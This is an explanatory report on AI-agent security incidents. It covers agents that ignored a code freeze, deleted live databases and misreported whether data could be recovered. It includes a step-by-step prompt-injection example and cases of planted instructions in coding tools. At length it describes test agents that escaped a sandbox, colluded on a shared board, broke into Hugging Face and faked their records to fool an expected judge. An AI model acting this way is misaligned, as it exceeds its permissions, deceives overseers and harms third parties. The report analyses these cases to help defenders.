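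Even in these cases, according to Anthropic, people generally chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious break-ins in its report, a person directed every step. Autonomy mainly makes attacks cheaper, so more victims become worth attacking, as Brundage and colleagues expected in 2018.

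Some attackers also hijacked the accounts that paid for their agents. A lone activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys to other people's AI services. The activist's use was mixed in with the legitimate owners' use, which makes it harder to apply bans and other defences aimed at malicious users.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The people behind GTG-1002 had to build their own framework, but a year later an attacker could download ARTEX, an open-source network-testing program that a Chinese security engineer released in the summer of 2026. The user describes an objective in ordinary language, and agents carry it out using whichever AI model the user has connected.

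On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a tool that automates cyberattacks. According to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, some attackers gained privileged access to an organisation less than three hours after first targeting it, with little human input once they had set the objective. Both criminals and state-backed groups were using the tool. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, criminals took personal information on about 67,000 people, according to the text of the alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Greig also links ARTEX to attacks on Japanese financial institutions and describes national scandals in both countries. Another attack, on customers of a cloud backup service, led to attempted sign-ins to the systems of more than 2,250 downstream organisations. The FBI did not report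 how many succeeded.

ARTEX's developer denied responsibility for the crimes and took the program down in October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which were capable and cheap and showed no obvious safeguards when the user described the work as security testing.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its assessment within a few weeks. On 3 November it warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that AI was already helping software companies find far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks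 since September. The agency blamed frameworks such as ARTEX, combined with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

The NCSC's findings support Beaumont's point about ordinary techniques. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agents worked faster, searched more exhaustively and cost little to run. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that they also made a lot of noise, which makes them easy to detect for now, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that some of the attacks nevertheless took services offline, and others gave attackers a foothold from which people or agents could continue.

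On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of such programs. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) describes a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Since at least October, attackers had been using these programs against organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement.

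With this warning, the FBI published 102 internet addresses and other indicators, the kind of evidence that critics said Anthropic's report lacked. The FBI named no victims and did not say how many incidents there were, so the warning establishes that the campaigns exist but not how large they are. People still pick the targets and supervise the runs in these "largely automated" attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a brief summary of reporting by The Hacker News.

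In mid-November, outages struck Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several American banks within days of one another, just as the FBI published its first alert. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence has emerged that ARTEX caused any of them, despite speculation that it did.

Because AI agents move much faster than human attackers, the FBI recommends that organisations let their systems automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, and have security staff review the response afterwards.

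## Software agents that delete data or follow hidden instructions

An AI agent can destroy a company's data while doing ordinary work for someone who means no harm. Software developers often give coding agents access to the same databases, servers and cloud accounts that the developers use, so an agent that misjudges one step can damage any of them. Outsiders can also plant instructions where an agent will read them.

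### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was trying out "vibe coding", in which the user describes an app in ordinary language and an agent writes the code. He used Replit, a platform that builds and hosts such apps. After nine days, the app had a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

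Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing without his approval. He repeated the order many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. Then some of its database queries came back empty, and it ran commands that wiped the live data.

According to Fortune (2025), when Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked, run unauthorised commands and ignored the instruction to wait for approval. It also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had been building the app for only nine days. The agent's account is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the actual cause.

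The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. He accused the agent of a cover-up, and SFist (2025) reported his claim that it had also fabricated reports and user data. But SaaStr found that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups, so its statement about recovery may have been a wrong guess rather than a cover-up. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that reverses database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

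Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes. Each app would have separate databases for development and live data, and by default the agent could change only the development database. Replit also made restoring data easier, gave the agent access to the documentation, and began work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

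SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a true freeze. The main weakness had been that the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and nothing in the platform enforced it. Separating the databases addressed this. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. Replit also keeps a history of both databases so that users can restore them.

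### Kiro and the AWS outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a similar problem with its own coding agent, Kiro. In mid-December 2025, a system that shows AWS customers their spending went down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

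Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers had also not needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

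These accounts are easier to reconcile than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved but called this a coincidence, saying the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. The misconfigured access explains how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Rebuilding from scratch is often a sensible repair on a test system, but an engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated to do it on a live one. Amazon's main remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, makes sense under either explanation.

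The parties also disagree about another, earlier outage. Employees told the Financial Times that it involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In March 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a further dispute, over whether AI had contributed to incidents at Amazon. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and according to CNBC, the reference disappeared before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. The public evidence doesn't show how much the agents' decisions contributed to any of these incidents.

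### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is better documented because both PocketOS and the company that hosted its data published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events of Friday 24 April in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

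Crane's team was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a version of the system meant for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway.

The agent needed a token to do this, so it searched and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's team had created that token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and removed the volume's backups too.

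Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them, and wrote that it had broken this rule. The rule did not strictly cover the deletion, because the agent had deleted the volume without using Git, a program for tracking versions of code. A broader rule might not have prevented it. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. He argues that written rules are only advice to an agent, and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits.

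On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect their cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the main facts. The agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume, although nobody had told it to delete a database. Railway recovered all the data after Crane wrote his account.

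The two accounts differ on what Railway offered. Crane wrote that every token had full power over a customer's systems. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious, and the easiest path gave too much access. Crane also believed that the only recent backups had been deleted with the volume, while Abdelwahab describes separate disaster backups at another site. Both sides had an interest in their own account, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway was protecting its reputation. They agree, however, that the token could do far more than its purpose required.

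Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to cancel the deletion. The agent deleted the volume through a request sent directly by software, and Railway had not offered the delay for those requests. After the incident, Railway extended it to them.

### How prompt injection works

The agents at Replit, AWS and PocketOS took their bad steps without any outsider's help. With prompt injection, an outsider hides the bad step in something the agent reads. Suppose a bookkeeper at a garden centre uses an agent to pay suppliers:

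1. A stranger emails the garden centre an invoice. In tiny white letters, it tells any AI system reading it to replace the compost supplier's bank details with the stranger's.
2. The bookkeeper, who can't see the white letters, asks the agent to read the month's invoices and prepare the payments.
3. The scaffolding opens the invoice and adds all of its text to the model's input, along with the bookkeeper's request.
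4. The model writes a command to change the bank details, as if the bookkeeper had asked for it.
5. The scaffolding runs the command with the bookkeeper's credentials, so the accounting system records an ordinary change by an authorised user.
6. The agent saves the new details in its notes, and next month's payment goes to the stranger too.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how harm spreads through this kind of loop. Hostile text affects a decision, the decision changes the agent's memory or an outside system, and the agent later reads the result and acts on it. The paper examines 22 studies that attacked agents and published code or data. Most of the evidence came from single agents, and attacks that persist over time, as in the last step of the example, received less attention.

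Ordinary programs can often keep commands and data apart. When a shop's website looks up a customer, it can send the command and the customer's name to the database separately. The database then treats whatever was typed into the name field as data, even if it was a command.

A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the invoice as one sequence of text, and it uses the whole sequence to work out what to write next. Developers can mark where each part came from and train the model to give a document less authority than the user. That makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the invoice, but this is a learned tendency, and new wording may get around it.

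Developers can't simply train models to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want an agent to follow some of those instructions. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the installation guide. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write an instruction that appears to serve it.

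### Hidden instructions in real coding tools

In July 2025, a hacker planted a prompt in Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. The prompt instructed an AI agent to erase the user's files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater" and to have had enough access to do much more damage.

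On 13 July, the hacker proposed a change to the extension's public code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reported that the hacker claimed to have then received administrator credentials. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) more specifically attributes the breach to a token with too much access, held by the system that built the extension. The hacker used this token to add the malicious code. Amazon's release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, which came out on 17 July.

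AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. The company replaced the credentials and released a clean version. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times across all versions, but that figure does not show how many received the bad one.

In this case, unlike the garden centre example, the hacker put the instructions inside the tool itself, where users would have had even less chance of noticing them. Amazon's tools were also open to the more usual kind of prompt injection. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that a malicious file could inject instructions if a user with an open chat deliberately had the agent read it. Some of the commands could run without a person's confirmation, and invisible characters could disguise them.

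A more recent case involved AGENTS.md, a file in which developers leave standing instructions for coding agents. On 22 October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). It contained instructions for a coding agent to install a software package already known to be malicious. Forever Security said it stopped the agent before any code ran but could not work out how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

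Press coverage made the incident sound worse than it was. The headline *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) fits the company's tests better than the customer's case. The planted file is still an awkward problem for defenders, because agents are supposed to obey AGENTS.md files. An agent that starts work in the Downloads folder has to tell whether its user or a stranger wrote the file. David advises people never to start an agent in a folder they don't control.

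Hidden instructions can also expose data. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for managing software projects, can lead an agent to sensitive data. The agent uses the developer's own permissions to access it.

### Limiting what an agent can destroy

Three older safeguards would have prevented or limited most of this damage. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access a task needs. Separate backups are copies that cannot be deleted with the same credentials as the original. Reversible actions are ones people can undo, for example because the system waits two days before erasing anything permanently.

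| Case | Least privilege | Separate backups | Reversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Would have prevented the deletion if the agent had been unable to change live data | Would have mattered if Lemkin's recovery had failed | Would have spared Lemkin the alarm if the agent had pointed him to the restore feature |
| Kiro | Would have prevented the outage if Kiro had been unable to delete a live environment | Little help, because the reported harm was downtime | A delayed deletion would probably have shortened the outage |
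| PocketOS | Would have prevented the deletion if the token had worked only for web addresses | A recent copy under PocketOS's control would have shortened the disruption | A 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS undo the deletion at once |
| Amazon Q | A narrower token would have kept the hacker's code out of the release | Would have limited the loss if the code had run | Would have helped with cloud resources that had a deletion delay, but less with files on a user's computer |
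| Planted AGENTS.md | Would have blocked the attack if the agent had been unable to install software | Could have restored damaged files, but not stolen secrets | Removing the package would not have recovered anything it had copied |

Least privilege is the only one of the three that helps much against theft, because restoring a backup doesn't make stolen data secret again. In the Azure DevOps attack, for example, it would limit which data the agent could read.

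The NCSC recommended similar limits in August 2026, according to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*. It advised giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. For riskier uses, it advised running agents in a sandbox that allows only approved network connections. Credentials that expired after an hour would probably have protected PocketOS, because the token in the old file would no longer have worked. Separate identities would have helped at AWS, where agents had the same permissions as the engineers who used them.

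Least privilege takes effort, however, because someone has to work out in advance what a task requires. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stops halfway and the user has to grant more. A busy developer may prefer to grant everything at the start, especially if the broadest token is the easiest to create, as at Railway.

A confirmation step can make a deletion harder to trigger by accident, but an agent can often complete the step itself, for example by typing the name of the volume when a website asks for it. Crane therefore suggests sending the confirmation request through another channel, such as a text message to a person's phone. This helps only if the agent can't read that person's messages.

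### Whether agents only inherit old risks

Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, similarly calls securing agents "not a new challenge" and treats it as threat modelling and risk management. It recommends adapting the roles that organisations already give employees, so that a compromised agent exposes no more than a compromised employee would.

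The three deletions support much of this argument. In each one, the agent had access it did not need, and a careless engineer could have caused the same damage. The remedies also long predate AI agents. Amazon made a similar argument in defence of Kiro, blaming the access its engineer had and denying that the AI was at fault.

But excessive access does no harm until someone or something uses it. A conventional script for managing web addresses could have used PocketOS's token for years without deleting anything, because its programmer would have written only the commands for that task. The agent was solving a problem nobody had planned for, so it looked for a token and tried using it for a deletion.

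Abdelwahab thinks this kind of improvisation separates agents from the people Railway designed its system for. He argues that a person who types a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. The agent may not understand that one volume is for testing and another keeps a business running. Human engineers make these mistakes too, and Abdelwahab's employer had a reason to emphasise the agent's part. Still, his description closely fits the PocketOS case, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed about staging.

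Abdelwahab adds that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, whereas a person would stop and ask for help. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then base further actions on it. The three deletions provide little evidence for this. At PocketOS, a single request caused all the damage, and at Replit, the agent made things worse mainly by giving Lemkin false information about recovery.

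The evidence about speed is stronger. A person watching the PocketOS agent would have had nine seconds to notice the deletion, understand it and intervene. Most people could not have reacted before Railway's old system carried out the request, so protection had to be in place beforehand.

Even Cisco Talos concedes that familiar controls may fall short. An agent can do the same task differently each time, so a fixed list of allowed and forbidden actions may miss a harmful one. Cisco Talos suggests that a person or a second AI model judge an action's likely consequences without regard to the agent's goal. Companies have since tested automatic review of this kind against prompt injection. Agents' variability also weakens Cisco Talos's advice to adapt employees' roles for them. Those roles were designed around a person's pace and caution, so an agent may need less access than the person it works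 for.

Prompt injection also has precedents, such as email attachments that install malware when someone opens them. Those attacks usually depend on the victim running a program or on a flaw in the software that opens the file. But plain text can be enough to hijack an agent, which may then use any permission its user has given it.

The published cases don't show that agents make more mistakes than people, because they don't include how many similar tasks agents completed safely. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that agents make more mistakes. Cosgrove and Cisco Talos are probably right that companies should start by narrowing access, which would have prevented all three deletions. The claim that agents create no new risk is much weaker, because an agent can find and use excessive access that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

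Restricting an agent's access is also less effective when the task itself is dangerous. An agent that clears old records from a live database, for example, needs permission to delete records. The company then has to rely on backups, a way to undo the deletion, or someone checking the command before it runs.

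## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

The agents at Replit, AWS and PocketOS damaged systems that people had connected them to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sandbox, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to do anything outside the test.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible, and published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let the three read records of what the agents did, including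 the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked.

### Hugging Face, the test and the two models

Researchers and companies use Hugging Face's website to share AI models and datasets. Some datasets are public, and others are open only to people the owner approves. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview them, and the agents got in through this processing.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can turn a flaw that crashes a program into a way to take the program over. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system.

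Each task is a capture-the-flag exercise. The agent receives a program with a known flaw and an input that triggers it. It must retrieve a flag, which is hidden text that it can reach only by running code it should not be able to run. It must also use the flaw it was given, so a second AI model reads the record of the agent's work and fails it if it took another route. In May 2026, the two best models solved 157 and 120 of the tasks, with two hours per task.

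OpenAI ran the test on its own computers in July, but without the second check, so an agent that submitted the right flag would have passed however it got the flag. The agents did not know that the second check was missing. They had read the paper by Wang and colleagues and assumed that a model would read their records, and much of what they did over the next few days was an attempt to fool that model.

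About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unnamed research model. According to OpenAI, it was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. OpenAI ran both models with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release", but a week later it clarified that the model was a prototype it had never intended to release.

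### Notes between agents in May and June

The agents that took the test had no direct internet connection. To let them install software, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. Many agents shared this copy, so a file that one agent left there was visible to others.

On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not access. It tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through Artifactory, and left a file there. On 12 May, another agent was missing a file of protein data. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for a copy. Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May and added their own.

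By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information in the notes. A month later, agents taking ExploitGym gave themselves administrator access to Artifactory. They used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the notes. OpenAI also blocked the routes it knew the agents had used. The people in charge of incident response had not yet understood what the notes meant, and the security tests resumed on 7 July.

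OpenAI had trained the research model during the same period, so some of that training took place while agents could exchange notes and reach the internet in ways OpenAI had not intended.

### The message board of 8 July

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents got onto the internet again through Artifactory. The first site they reached was a public list of software bugs.

That afternoon, an agent discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the program threw away the output of the flawed part before anything else could use it. At about 23:00, the agent created a folder whose name asked other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way. One agent that found them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

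By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board. Most of these agents had impossible tasks and had looked for a way to cheat.

Within an hour of the first message, an agent had worked out how the test generated its flags, and another later confirmed that the method gave the right answer. Any of the agents could then have passed by submitting a flag. But they expected the imaginary judge to search their records for the first place the flag appeared, and to fail any agent that had not obtained it through the intended flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag.

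The board's users therefore worked on ways around the judge. Some tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier versions, while others tried to falsify the records of their own work or interfere with the scoring. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

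The agents also developed rules for working together. They set up mailboxes and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared equipment. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically. These rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

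Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Recruiters looked for agents that were poisoned or had little budget left, and pressed them to volunteer. One poisoned agent with a large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." These experiments produced information that no agent could have gathered alone. For example, some agents left behind small programs that reported on the scoring after the agents had stopped running. But by 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scoring.

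### The intrusion of 11–13 July

On 9 July, agents took over a security-testing program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet without a login. The program ran outside OpenAI's network, so the agents could use it to run commands and send requests more freely. Modal's own platform was unaffected.

The same day, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. It contained records of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The agent asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. On 10 July, another agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

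Early on 11 July, that second agent uploaded a dataset designed to exploit the preview system. A Hugging Face server processed the dataset and returned private files, including credentials for Hugging Face's systems. Over the next few hours, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. At about 16:00 UTC, one of them found a way to run its own commands on a worker, a program that processes datasets on Hugging Face's servers.

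According to OpenAI, the agents then ran code on 41 workers and took full control of at least one of the machines those workers ran on. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, internal messaging system and code storage. In under 13 hours, they went from a single worker to high-level access in several clusters (groups of linked machines). They downloaded four private code repositories, and one agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's code that never became part of any release.

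Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of almost three a minute for more than four days. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also read some technical records of search queries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

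Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the board (58%) took part. This share understates how readily agents joined, because some of the 1,200 were not running at the right time. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs, but could not find out what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

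Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. In its disclosure, Hugging Face discussed whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a downloaded model without safeguards. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. Neither Hugging Face nor Axios yet knew that nobody had requested the attack, which looked to the victim much like one that a criminal had delegated to AI agents.

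### The compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July

OpenAI kept running ExploitGym after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to break out of their container, take control of the host machine and move on to connected systems.

In a separate run on the same day, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory. They used these to make themselves administrators again. From there, they gained control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and obtained credentials for other internal services. They also created connections that could have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's research systems to internet traffic.

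OpenAI says agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, that day. None of the activity affected customer data or the company's products. An alert about the agents' behaviour led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken two of the same credentials, which connected the two investigations.

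OpenAI treats this compromise as separate because it did not contribute to the one at Hugging Face. But the two were related, since agents on 19 July used material that agents from the earlier period had left behind. What an agent had learned could therefore outlast its run if another agent could find its notes.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July, Hugging Face saw the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI similarly said that the models had tried to obtain solutions from Hugging Face's database.

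Based on the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues think instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many were already sure that their tasks had no solution, and they already had a way to generate the flags. They still needed a way to satisfy the judge, and they hoped to find its code on Hugging Face, or records of earlier attempts that would show how it worked.

To check this, the investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

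| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the model labeled about 60 agents as trying to understand the scoring and about 30 as looking for solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two reasons overlap, because an agent might use the records of earlier attempts for either purpose. The stolen datasets could also have served both purposes, so they don't show which reason was the main one.

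Even so, the investigators' conclusion is better supported. Hugging Face had to infer a motive from commands, while Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents wrote before they acted. That is also better evidence than the Replit agent's confession, which came only after the damage was done. But many agents had no clear plan. The first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned vaguely that it might find useful records there and could help the wider group.

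Under either account, no agent is known to have sought Hugging Face's data for its own sake or aimed to harm the company. The agents treated a real business as a possible source of information about a test.

### Agents that knew the attack was out of scope

The test's instructions told each agent to use only the flaw it had been given. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

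Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was a legitimate part of its task. But they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts. Agents in that sample commonly recognized that the attack was not legitimate, but the researchers can't tell from it what share of the 700 attackers did.

At least one agent came across another agent's hostile datasets, judged the activity malicious and decided to stay away from it. Others ruled out only specific actions. One agent had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it for that, but it kept its other stolen credentials and carried on. Another found a way to send email from the base on Modal and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a restricted dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (deceiving people to get access), and the first agent complied.

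These cases show that the models could recognise a limit and sometimes kept to one. But knowing that an action was wrong rarely stopped them, and on the board they could seek approval from agents with the same interest in cheating. An agent with an impossible task could also see hundreds of others doing what it was considering.

None of the agents told a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one.

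### How the agents falsified their records

The agents believed a judge would read their records, so they worked hard to change them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators read, contain false entries, in which an agent appears to run one command but has arranged for something else to happen. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious test of the technique. The agents also tried to erase earlier entries, which would have helped those that were poisoned, but apparently had not succeeded by 13 July.

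When the agents reasoned about records, they were almost always considering how to fool the automated scoring. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people. The clearest examples involved Hugging Face, such as the proposed code change, which an agent had labelled as harmless diagnostics. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but a false entry may still mislead a person who reads it later, even if it was meant to fool the scoring.

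The two August accounts seem to conflict on this point. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found false output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues add that they would have been less likely to notice a better forgery.

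### How impossible tasks led agents to the board

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. The evidence is strongest for the impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, across many attempts, made up 22% of all 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board.

Suppose the agents had discussed exactly 100 tasks. Then 93 would have come from the 198 unsolved ones and 7 from the other 700:

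- For unsolved tasks, 93 ÷ 198 ≈ 0.47.
- For the rest, 7 ÷ 700 = 0.01.

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board (0.47 ÷ 0.01). The total of 100 cancels out, but rounding affects the ratio slightly. If the true share was between 92.5% and 93.5%, the ratio was between 44 and 51.

This is a very strong association, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from impossibility. Agents with hard tasks also worked for longer, which gave them more time to find the board. OpenAI found that an agent was more likely to take part the more reasoning it was allowed, and that its models rarely gave up on a task. Persistence is useful on tasks that have a solution, but it leaves an agent with only illegitimate options to try when the task is impossible.

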